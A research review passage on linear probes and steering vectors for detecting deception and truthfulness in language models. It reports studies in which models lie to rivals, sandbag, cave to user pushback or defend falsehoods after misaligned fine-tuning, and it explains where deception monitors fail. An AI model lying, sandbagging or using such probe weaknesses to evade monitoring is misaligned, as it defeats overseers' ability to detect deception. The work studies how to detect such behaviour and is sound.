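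A deception probe can fail on new data because the model's hidden states don't represent deception linearly, because the honest and deceptive training examples also differed in some other way, or because "deception" covers several things that have different directions.

Training new probes on the difficult data can show whether the signal is nonlinear. It is if a linear probe fails there and a nonlinear one succeeds. Natarajan and colleagues trained linear probes on part of each of ten datasets and tested them on the rest. The AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. In Kumar's data, a neural network did no better than a linear probe. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested a probe that can use products of pairs of features. On the denials of hazardous knowledge, it did as badly as the linear one, with AUROCs of 0.12 to 0.16 in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. But a linear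 probe trained on half of those denials, using a follow-up question, scored about 0.95 on the other half.

Some linear direction therefore separates lies from honest replies within most datasets, and nonlinearity does not explain the failures well. This does not prove the direction reads deception. For the denials, an AUROC of 0.95 is barely above the 0.916 that Al Zami and colleagues got from Llama's wording alone.

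Kumar's principal component result does not rule out a single direction for deception, though he claims it does. The first principal component of his data gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, but an ordinary linear probe, which also reads a single direction, scored at least 0.998 on the same data. The direction in which hidden states vary the most need not be the one that separates lies from truths. His transfer results are better evidence against a *universal* direction. In the 27B model, a probe trained on instructed lies scored 0.147 on MASK, a dataset of models contradicting their own beliefs under pressure.

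**Is the training contrast confounded?** A researcher can test this by changing the training examples so that the suspected confound no longer accompanies the concept, while keeping the model, the test data and the type of probe fixed. If transfer recovers, the old contrast was confounded. Von Klinski's new probe comes close to this design. It differs from the older probe, which was trained on statements in a chat, mainly in its use of forced wrong answers, though it also has one extra topic. The AUROC on characters rose from 0.885 with the older probe to 0.976 with the new one.

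Scores far below 0.5 also point to a companion. If two kinds of lie merely had unrelated directions, a probe for one should score about 0.5 on the other. An AUROC of 0.12 means that whatever the probe reads has changed sides, although it could also mean that the two kinds of lie really do have opposite directions, as Moustafa and colleagues suggest. (The next section looks at truth directions that reverse with context.)

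Al Zami and colleagues built directions from the difference between a model's hidden states when it plays deceptive and honest characters, adding characters who deny what they know. They then held the wording constant by comparing lies and honest replies that all consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." In Llama and Qwen, their three main directions did no better than random ones at telling these lies from the honest replies, so they had mostly been detecting the wording of a denial.

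A second direction, computed as a difference in means, did better. Al Zami and colleagues put the same scripted denial after 60 questions that the model can answer and 60 that nobody can, so the denial was a lie in the first group and honest in the second. The direction separated the lies from the honest denials in two models, narrowly in a third, and not in the fourth. Because the questions differ between the groups, this comparison doesn't rule out everything that might accompany lying.

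Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, restricted what the probe could use without changing the training examples. They trained it on role-play in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on three of Goldowsky-Dill's scenarios. They split the training hidden states into 100 principal components and searched for the small subset that transferred best, which had 8 to 15 components depending on the scenario.

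| Test scenario | All features | Best few components | Components chosen by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on insider trading | 0.706 | 0.929 | 0.881 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.832 | 0.662 |

In the third scenario, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874. The middle column is an upper limit, because the search used labelled examples from the test scenario. For the last column, a language model picked 19 components whose descriptions sounded general, without using any test data. This closed 78 per cent of the gap for insider trading but only 25 per cent for sandbagging. In both scenarios, the role-play data contained a usable signal that the ordinary probe had mixed with less general features.

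If deception is several things rather than one, probes should still fail to transfer between types after researchers remove everything that accompanies deception, while a probe for each type should work well. None of these experiments quite tests that. Natarajan's matched probes, Kumar's transfer failures and Luikham's cosines all fit the idea, but changing the type of lie in those studies also changed the prompts, roles and wording. I think confounded training contrasts are the explanation with the strongest direct evidence so far. Several kinds of deception may well exist too, but to show it, researchers would have to vary the type while keeping everything else the same.

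### What kind of variety helps

Training a probe on several kinds of lies together doesn't reliably solve the problem. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or all three, and the mixture wasn't the best choice for any of their four test sets. Al Zami and colleagues had more success in Llama. If denials of hazardous knowledge are excluded, probes trained on all but one of their datasets had an average AUROC of about 0.92 on the held-out one, about the same as their best character direction.

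Probes improved most clearly when the variety in their training data separated lying from a particular feature that accompanied it, as with Kumar's styles and von Klinski's forced wrong answers. A probe trained on three kinds of lie that all break the same instruction still learns to detect compliance.

This is also why Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to begin with a threat model, which states what deception they fear and where it might happen. An organisation that fears a model will hide its abilities during safety tests, known as sandbagging, can build the training contrast around concealment. In their data, this raised the AUROC on sandbagging from 0.518 to 0.657, though the detector was still weak.

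### Why most alarms can be false

A threat model should also include how common the deception is, because a detector with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of a model's 100,000 replies are lies. If the cut-off flags 1 per cent of the 99,900 honest replies, the detector will raise 999 false alarms. Even if it also catches every lie, only 9 per cent of its 1,099 alarms will be correct.

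The table adds an assumption, that the readings of lies and honest replies follow two bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC | Honest replies flagged | Lies caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 1% | 56 | 999 | 5% |
| 0.96 | 0.01% | 11 | 10 | 52% |
| 0.999 | 1% | 98 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 0.01% | 74 | 10 | 88% |

With an AUROC of 0.96, the auditor must either accept a large number of false alarms or miss nearly nine lies in ten. The detector would be much more useful where lies are common. If 1 reply in 10 were a lie, 86 per cent of its alarms would be correct at the 1 per cent cut-off.

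Real detectors can do worse than the bell curves suggest. Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors, with cut-offs set to flag 1 per cent of each dataset's honest replies, and none caught more than 47 per cent of the lies on any model. At that rate, if 1 reply in 1,000 were a lie, a detector would flag 1,046 of every 100,000 replies, and 47 of those would be lies.

A cut-off set on one kind of text may also fail on another. In Llama, one probe ranked the denials of hazardous knowledge well, but it caught none of the lies when its cut-off was set to flag 1 per cent of replies to ordinary instructions. An auditor therefore has to set the cut-off on honest replies from the setting being audited, and needs tens of thousands of them to measure a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000.

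## Does a direction keep its meaning as the context changes?

A direction does not reliably keep its meaning as the context changes. One that separates true from false answers in short prompts can score false answers above true ones later in a conversation, mainly on questions about the conversation's topic. A likely reason is that in ordinary prompts the true answer is also the one that fits the context, so the direction may track either truth or fit. A probe trained on contexts where the two differ can still identify the true answer, though the clearest evidence for this comes from a simple game.

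### A score for factuality

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a factuality direction in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They used yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and made "yes" and "no" correct equally often, so a probe couldn't succeed by telling the two words apart. They gave the model each question once with "yes" as its answer and once with "no", and recorded the hidden state at the answer. They trained a logistic regression probe on these states to separate factual from non-factual answers.

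Their margin score shows how well the direction works on a set of questions:

margin = the sum, over all questions q, of φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)

Here φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the factual answer and a⁻ is the non-factual one. The table gives invented scores for two questions.

| Question | Point in the conversation | Factual answer | Non-factual answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | 2 | −1 | 3 |
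| 2 | Start | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| 1 | End | −2 | 2 | −4 |
| 2 | End | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The margin falls from 8 to −3. A negative margin means the direction scores the wrong answers higher overall, although here it still ranks the answers to question 2 correctly. A shift that affects both answers equally does not change the margin, but it can cause a fixed cut-off to misclassify answers.

### Opposite day

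The first test was a scripted conversation of three exchanges. The user says it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of each real answer. The model then answers two example questions wrongly. After the user's announcement, the direction was much worse at separating factual from non-factual answers to new questions. After the examples, it ranked the non-factual answers higher. A direction for ethics also reversed, and both results recurred in Qwen3 14B, with more noise.

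Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the direction tracked which answer the model was supposed to give, so they refitted it on each general question both with and without the opposite-day prompt. The factual answer is the expected one only without the prompt, so a direction that fits both cases can't simply track the expected answer.

### Consciousness and chakras

Next, they replayed two conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part in them. One was a published conversation with another model about that model's consciousness. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god.

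The refitted direction's margin for general facts stayed roughly the same throughout, but its margin for questions about each conversation's topic became negative. This happened at nearly every layer where the direction could identify general facts at all. Gemma's own answers changed too, as these percentages of factual answers show:

| Questions | Empty context | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
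|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The consciousness result depends on debatable labels. The researchers count "no" as the factual answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences), which some philosophers would dispute. The chakras conversation is a clearer test because its claims are more plainly false.

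The researchers also reused the user's messages from the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies, since replaying another model's words might seem unnatural. The margin reversed again. The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the margin changed little in the 4-billion-parameter one.

Explicit fiction moved the readings much less than the conversations did. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly moved them, and one about a conscious language model named Gemma moved them somewhat more. False claims in the context are therefore not enough on their own to cause the reversal, although two stories are a small sample.

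The effect of steering could also change with context. To test this, the researchers fitted a separate direction at the token before the answer. In an empty context, adding this direction made Gemma more likely to say "yes". After the chakras conversation, adding it made Gemma more likely to say "no" to questions about chakras. On consciousness questions, the effect was similar before and after the conversation.

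### What could have changed?

The reversal could mean that the conversation changed what the model represents as fact, or that the hidden states represent what someone in the model's current role would say. It could also mean that the direction never separated truth from the expected answer, which would make it a faulty instrument.

Lampinen and colleagues favour the role-play explanation. In one script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, and Gemma's readings swing back and forth as it switches sides. A lasting change in what the model represents as fact would not reverse with every speaker. The chakras readings also moved partway back after one exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies.

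Role-play sometimes affects truth readings less strongly. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play historical characters such as Darwin. They scored false statements that a character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", with a probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements. On their scale, false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

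Fine-tuning on 300 replies in character made the model adopt the character's identity in 98 per cent of tests. But the truth scores of falsehoods the character believes rose by only 0.05, to 0.43, compared with 0.86 for statements that were accepted in the character's time and are true today. When challenged, the model defended these falsehoods only 14 per cent of the time. Describing the character in a system prompt also shifted the scores only slightly. A model can therefore assert a falsehood in character without its truth score reversing.

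Shifts can be larger after other kinds of training. Sturgeon and colleagues also tested a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice. Its scores for falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and it defended its false claims 56 per cent of the time.

Sturgeon's results may differ from Lampinen's partly because they were measured differently. Sturgeon and colleagues read the last token of a complete statement in the user's turn, while Lampinen and colleagues read the model's own "yes" or "no". A one-word answer may depend more on the role than a self-contained statement does. Position in the conversation can't be the whole explanation, because moving the statements to the model's turn changed Sturgeon's results little.

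### When truth and the expected answer share a label

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) tested the third explanation in a game where the truth and the expected answer can differ. A system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit correctly to an ally and the opposite to a rival.

| Who asks | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
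| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On the ally trials, the labels for "truth" and "prescribed answer" are identical. If a researcher trains a probe only on these trials, the training data can't show which of the two the probe detects. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between labels perfect aliasing. It is an extreme case of the confounded training contrasts that affect deception probes.

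On rival trials, the labels for truth and for the prescribed answer are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for them add up to 1. An AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive trial above a random negative one, counting ties as half, so swapping the labels turns 0.1 into 0.9. An AUROC far below 0.5 for truth is therefore also a high AUROC for the prescribed answer, and it doesn't show that the model has lost or hidden the truth.

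Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to the rival every time. The model answered with one of two letters, whose meanings changed from trial to trial. He then compared a probe fitted on ally trials with one fitted on both ally and rival trials. Both probes predicted the true bit from the final layer's hidden states.

| Model | Behaviour towards rivals | AUROC for truth, fitted on allies | AUROC for truth, fitted on both |
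|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (three training runs) | always lies | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, version 1 | always lies | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, version 2 | gives the same answer whatever the bit | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B | gives the same answer whatever the bit | 0.969 | 1.000 |

A linear probe could still recover the truth in every case. Aliasing does not necessarily make a probe reverse. In the models in the last two rows, the ally probe still ranked the true bits correctly, because what a probe reads depends on the model's hidden states as well as the labels.

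The mixed probe had advantages besides the separated labels. It was trained on labelled rival trials and about twice as many examples, and Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal numbers of examples. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may have read a stored copy of it. To check this, he had an instructed Gemma work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. The mixed probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was reading the result of a computation, but no model lied reliably in this harder version.

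### Why the refitted direction still reversed

Aliasing explains the opposite-day reversal well. In an empty context, the factual answer is also the expected one, but on opposite day they differ. Lampinen's refit resembles Jayabahu's mixed probe because its training examples include both situations.

But the refitted direction still reversed on consciousness and chakras. A second alias could explain this. The example in the table is a question whose true answer is "no".

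| Context | True answer | Expected answer | What the role treats as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | no | no | no |
| Opposite day | no | yes | no |
| End of the chakras conversation | no | yes | yes |

On opposite day, the model plays someone who knows the facts and says the opposite, while in the chakras conversation it plays someone who sincerely asserts the false claims. The refit used only the first two contexts, where the true answer always matches what the role treats as true, so it separated truth from the expected answer but not from what the role treats as true. On this account, the second and third explanations are compatible, because the hidden states follow the role and the direction is therefore a poor measure of truth.

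One test would be to refit the direction on questions with known answers inside conversations like these, then try it on a new conversation. If the refitted direction still ranked true answers above false ones, the model would still represent truth linearly. Von Klinski and colleagues' new lie probe gives some reason to expect this result, because it ranked true answers correctly even when the model was playing characters with false beliefs. But they tested it on short exchanges, not long conversations.

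### Rotation from layer to layer

A direction can also change between layers while the model processes a single prompt. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether statements were true, with one prompt telling it to be honest and others telling it to lie. At each layer, they computed the difference in means between true and false statements separately for the honest and lying prompts. The two resulting directions were roughly parallel in early layers, began to diverge around layer 9, then became perpendicular and ended up nearly opposite.

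We would see the same pattern whether the model turned its representation of truth around or added a representation of its upcoming answer. For example, the first number in a hidden state could represent truth and never change, while the second represents the upcoming answer and grows in later layers.

| Layer | Direction when honest | Direction when lying | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 |
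| Middle | (2, 2) | (2, −2) | 0 |
| Late | (2, 6) | (2, −6) | −0.8 |

The angle between the directions grows, but the first number still separates true from false statements at every layer. Averaging the two late directions gives (2, 0), which measures only truth. A mixed probe can therefore succeed at a layer where a probe fitted only on honest answers swaps true and false.

Yang and colleagues measured rotation as the largest drop in cosine from a layer in the first half of the model to a layer in the second half, which can be at most 2. Lying scored 1.45 on average. A task about left and right scored 1.40 when the model had to answer from the viewpoint of someone sitting opposite, so rotation is not specific to deception.

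The evidence for sycophancy is weaker than the paper's main text suggests. The score was 1.16, but the paper's own test with shuffled labels gave p = 0.63, so the score was no larger than chance would produce. The user in the prompts also always gives the wrong opinion, calling every true statement false, so the direction may track the user's opinion rather than the statement's truth.

Yang and colleagues also copied the average outputs of a few attention heads from lying runs into honest ones, which changed both the answers and the rotation. They conclude that the lying and the rotation have a common cause, not that the rotation causes the lying.

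Ordinary background text changes directions too. *How Context Shapes Truth* measured the angle between truth vectors computed with and without a passage related to the statement. In four models, the vectors were nearly at right angles in early layers and closest in the middle ones. Passages that contradicted the model's knowledge changed the direction more than passages that agreed with it. However, these vectors may partly represent an instruction, because each comes from comparing a prompt that tells the model to support a statement with one that tells it to refute it.

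### Using a short-prompt direction on a long conversation

A direction calibrated on short prompts may still rank answers correctly when they concern general facts unrelated to the conversation. But the cut-off between "factual" and "non-factual" needs checking, because all the scores moved towards "non-factual" in the consciousness conversation.

For claims about the conversation's topic, a high factuality reading is weak evidence that the claim is true or that the model would represent it as true elsewhere. It may show only that the claim fits the role the model is playing. A low reading is equally weak evidence of a lie. Correct readings on general facts don't rule out this problem, since Lampinen's direction classified general facts correctly but failed on claims about the topic.

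A better check is to copy the conversation and insert questions on the same topic, with known answers, at several points. If the readings have reversed, flipping their sign is unsafe, because in the scripted argument they reversed from one message to the next. Using an earlier layer would have worked in several of Jayabahu's models, where the ally probes ranked the true bits perfectly before reversing in later layers. But it isn't a general solution, because Gemma's topic readings reversed almost as soon as factuality became readable.

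Refitting the probe for each context can also create misleading differences. Jayabahu tested 14 variants of the instruction to deceive rivals on Llama 3.1 8B. Probes refitted on the ally trials for each variant had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, while a single probe fitted on a reference prompt stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one variant, both probes had perfect AUROCs on new ally trials, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986. Fixed probes can fail too. When Jayabahu applied a probe fitted on the stated bit to the inferred bit, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, although a refitted probe reached 1.000. He recommends reporting results from both fixed and refitted probes.

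Fitting the direction on compliant and deceptive contexts together is the most promising remedy, but it requires labeled examples of deception. An auditor looking for a kind of deception that nobody has caught yet may not have any.

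## Does steering along a direction show that it is the right one?

Successful steering shows that a direction gives some control over a model's behaviour, but not that the direction detects the concept well or that the model relies on it when nobody intervenes. In three recent models, the directions that best detected truthfulness and sentiment differed from the ones that best steered them. Failed steering is also hard to interpret, because the researchers may have chosen the wrong layer or strength.

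### The argument for intervening

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so researchers test for use by changing the model's hidden states. If the model represents politeness along a direction, adding that direction should make its replies more polite, and removing it should make them less polite. A direction that only correlates with politeness in the data should have neither effect.

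*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) writes the result of such an experiment as p(y | do(h := h + αv)), the probability of an output y when a researcher replaces the hidden state h with h + αv. If this probability changes with α, then v is a "control handle". The claim that the model *represents* politeness along v is stronger, because it means that v corresponds to a variable the model itself computes from the text and uses to produce its reply.

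### Why the best probe points elsewhere

The first section's toy model showed that linear discriminant analysis can tilt away from the difference in means. The direction it uses is called the Fisher discriminant:

w = Σ_W⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference in means, and Σ_W is the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how much the numbers in a hidden state vary, individually and together, among examples with the same label.

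Suppose each hidden state consists of two numbers, which have variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8 within each group. The difference in means is (1, 0), so the concept raises the first number and does not change the second. The inverse of the covariance matrix has rows (1, −0.8) and (−0.8, 1), both divided by 0.36. Multiplying this inverse by (1, 0) gives a direction proportional to (1, −0.8), which is about 39 degrees from the difference in means.

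The second number has the same average in both groups, but it helps the probe correct for variation in the first number that is unrelated to the concept. A doctor checking whether a child has had a growth treatment would similarly subtract the height expected at the child's age, even though the treatment doesn't change age. Steering along (1, −0.8) lowers the second number as well as raising the first, while the concept changes only the first.

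We can move gradually from one direction to the other by adding a constant λ to each variance before inverting the matrix. The AUROCs below assume that both groups follow bell curves.

| λ | Direction | Angle from difference in means | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.80) | 39° | 0.88 |
| 1 | (1, −0.40) | 22° | 0.84 |
| 10 | (1, −0.07) | 4° | 0.77 |
| unlimited | (1, 0) | 0° | 0.76 |

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this family of directions in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They used true and false answers to trivia-style questions for truthfulness, and restaurant and shop reviews for sentiment. A stronger push increases both the intended effect and the side effects, so they compared directions at equal side effects, scaling each push to change the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences by the same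 average amount.

Detection worked best when λ was near τ, the average within-class variance per dimension (which is 1 in the example). The best AUROCs were 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, which gives a direction much closer to the difference in means.

The next table shows the steering effect of the direction at λ = τ as a percentage of the effect of the difference in means. In the main runs, probing and steering used different texts. For sentiment, for example, probing used up to 120 words of a review, but the steering prompt had only the first 24 and an unfinished closing sentence. Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the experiment with matched texts.

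| Concept | Model | Main runs | Matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 100% | 54% |

The 130 per cent figure arises mainly because the difference in means steered Gemma much less in the matched run. Even in that run, the best steering directions were closer to the difference in means than the best probes were. For sentiment, an intermediate direction beat the difference in means by 27 to 56 per cent in the main runs, but this advantage disappeared in two of the three models when the texts were matched. The exact best direction for steering therefore depends on the set-up, though its separation from the best probe varied less.

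Sadeghi and Becker found this separation in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, although the ranges of near-best directions overlapped in four of the 59. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where steering along the difference in means had almost no effect.

They also transferred directions from one model to another, using linear maps they had fitted on neutral text. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the target model's above-chance AUROC. If the target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.96, keeping 85 per cent of the 0.46 above chance gives 0.89. Transferred differences in means kept 44 to 93 per cent of their steering effect, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of 12 comparisons. The comparison is rough because AUROCs near 1 can differ only slightly, and the 12 comparisons come from only three models. Still, a direction can detect a concept well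 in a new model and be much less useful for changing it.

### Many vectors, one behaviour

Even when steering works, a different vector might have worked equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour alone can never single out one vector. For a small push, the model's output scores change by approximately αJv, where the matrix J gives the effect of each number in the hidden state on each output score. If J sends some vector v₀ to zero, then

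J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv,

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. The vectors that J sends to zero form its null space.

Suppose a model's only output is the score h₁ + h₂, so h₃ has no effect. Steering with (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) or (1, 1, 5) raises the score by 2 each time. Testing the output cannot distinguish the first two vectors, even though they are at right angles.

The algebra is sound, but a real model may not meet its conditions. The argument requires J to have an exact null space, but a language model has far more output scores than numbers in its hidden state, so every direction could have at least a small effect. J also changes with the prompt. If one prompt's J maps only multiples of (0, 0, 1) to zero and another's maps only multiples of (0, 1, 0) to zero, no nonzero vector is in both null spaces, and an auditor who tests both prompts can distinguish v from v + v₀. The approximation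 also fails for large pushes.

The argument also considers only evidence from the output. An auditor with access to the hidden states can check which change occurs when a real text contains the concept. This might favour (2, 0, 0) over (1, 1, 5), although the answer may still depend on how the auditor words the texts.

Venkatesh and Kurapath support the argument with experiments on five traits, including formality, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They added random vectors at right angles to each steering vector and scored the resulting texts with classifiers. With ten random vectors per trait, the average difference in scores was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, which they consider negligible.

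However, their measurements of output scores show that these added vectors aren't in the null space. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector shifted the scores by 54 to 105 per cent as much as steering did. They stress that replacing the steering vector with a random one caused a larger shift. But replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length is a change √2 times as large as adding the perpendicular one, so the first shift should be about 0.71 times the second even if the model ignores nothing. In Qwen, the ratios were 0.67 to 0.73.

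Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the null space from how hidden states vary across 200 prompts, and found that Llama's vary mainly along about 60 of 4,096 directions. This doesn't show that a push along the other directions would have no effect on later layers, and they acknowledge that they haven't verified the link. Their results show that very different vectors can get similar scores from a classifier, so an auditor who checks only such scores can't claim to have found the model's unique politeness direction.

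### Effects through an unused route

A vector in the null space has no effect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a more misleading case, in which an intervention changes the output through a route that the model does not normally use.

A toy network turns an input x into the hidden state h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. An input of 1 gives (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, while 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5. In ordinary use, the output depends only on h₃, because h₂ is always zero.

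Now we copy the component along (1, 1, 0) from the second run into the first, which is a form of activation patching. This changes h₁ + h₂ to 5 and leaves h₁ − h₂ at 1, so the hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The direction tracks the input through h₁, which does not affect the output, and changes the output through h₂, which the input does not affect. The patch nevertheless makes the direction appear to hold the input's value.

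The paper's remedy is to remove the part of the direction that does not affect the output and repeat the patch. In the toy network this leaves only h₂, which is zero in both runs, so the patch has no effect and the illusion is exposed. Another check is to patch a component's whole hidden state. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case from the earlier work in which patching one direction in an MLP layer reduced a preference between two answers by 46.7 per cent, while patching the layer's entire output scored −8 per cent on the same measure. It also cites a reply in which other researchers argue that such effects can still be meaningful.

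### Removing a capitulation direction

Adding a direction tests whether it can produce a behaviour, while removing it (ablation) tests whether the behaviour depends on it. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) used ablation to study models that give up a correct answer when a user objects.

The researchers asked eight models trivia questions, then pushed back with remarks like "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each question on which a model sometimes switched to a wrong answer and sometimes held firm, they subtracted the average hidden state for holding from the average for switching. Comparing hidden states within the same question kept the direction from reflecting how easy the question was instead of whether the model held firm. They averaged these differences over questions to get each direction, then tested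 it on questions they had left out.

The researchers decided in advance that a usable direction needed an AUROC of at least 0.70 and a score well above those from shuffled labels. No direction in a model below 7 billion parameters met this standard. They then removed the direction at every layer in three models and counted how often correct answers became wrong.

| Model | AUROC | Flips before removal | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
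|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Only the direction with the highest AUROC had a detectable effect. The direction with an AUROC of 0.632 had none, although it scored well above its shuffled-label baseline, so a statistically significant probe can have little or no causal importance. Aamir and Bin Adil draw the stronger conclusion that a probe's quality predicts its causal relevance.

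Three models are too few to establish that, and they differ in size and family. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes a reduction of 4.8 points, so its direction may matter as much as the one in the 7B model. The Llama result is a clearer failure, but 13 per cent of that model's replies got stuck in repetition, with or without the direction. Qwen2.5-14B, with an AUROC of 0.720, would have been a useful fourth case, but Aamir and Bin Adil postponed its ablation to save money.

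Even in Qwen2.5-7B, about three quarters of the flips remained after the removal. The direction may also partly reflect the kind of pushback. Each question had only one objection of each kind, such as an emotional objection or an appeal to an expert, so a flip and a hold on the same question always followed different kinds of pushback. Directions fitted within each kind pointed broadly the same way, so the kind of pushback is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

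### Would a random direction do the same?

The control for the 7B ablation was a weak direction in a different model. Removing a random direction from the 7B model itself would have been a more direct test, because almost any disturbance can change some of a model's answers.

Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards admitting that they didn't know an answer. As a control, they also steered along random directions with the same side effect. On questions where the models gave inconsistent wrong answers, the chosen direction made them decline to answer more often, by 44 percentage points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Random directions added only 7, 9 and 1 points, so most of the effect was specific to the chosen direction. Steering also corrected 11, 3 and 3 per cent of the wrong answers to questions that the models sometimes got right. Random directions corrected 6, 6 and 9 per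 cent, so these corrections don't by themselves show that the chosen direction recovered knowledge.

A direction can beat this baseline even when it fails as a probe. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, trained probes to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 17 languages, then added each probe's direction to the model's activations as it read sentences in the other 16 languages. On average, this raised the log-odds of the grammatical sentence by 2.85 more than adding random directions did, a factor of about 17 in the odds. All 17 directions beat the random ones on average, including those for Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic, whose probes did no better than chance on new sentences in their own language.

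Comparing a concept direction with random directions doesn't show whether its effect is specific to the concept. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, therefore add another control. A "Paris" direction must make words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo, a "Tokyo" direction must do the opposite, and random directions must do neither. In five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, 71 to 100 per cent of 24 concepts passed.

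### An average can hide opposite effects

A vector can pass all these controls on average and still push the score the wrong way on many inputs. If steering raises a score by 2 on 55 per cent of inputs and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average effect is +0.65.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested steering in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. They computed difference-in-means directions from multiple-choice questions in 40 datasets. For each question, they measured how the model's preference for the target answer changed as they increased the steering strength. In several datasets, stronger steering reduced that preference on almost half of the questions.

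Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had balanced the answer letters in the training data, which prevents the average from simply pointing towards one letter. Some vectors still worked better when the target answer was "A", and others when it was "B".

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering is more successful when the differences for individual training pairs point in nearly the same direction as their average. Auditors can check this agreement before they steer, and low agreement suggests that steering may be unreliable. The offset concentration score measures the same kind of agreement for word pairs.

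Whether a vector favours right or wrong answers can also depend on which answer the model already gives more probability. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) tested a fixed vector in Gemma-3-4B that was meant to favour correct answers. The vector favoured whichever answer the model had initially given more probability, even when that answer was wrong. On a test where the model is usually right, such a vector would look like a truth direction, though it mostly strengthens the model's initial answer. Auditors can check for this by reporting the effect separately for questions that the model initially gets right and wrong.

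*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for such reversals. In its model of overlapping concepts, different hidden arrangements can produce the same difference vector, so the vector alone doesn't determine whether steering will help or harm.

### What a success and a failure license

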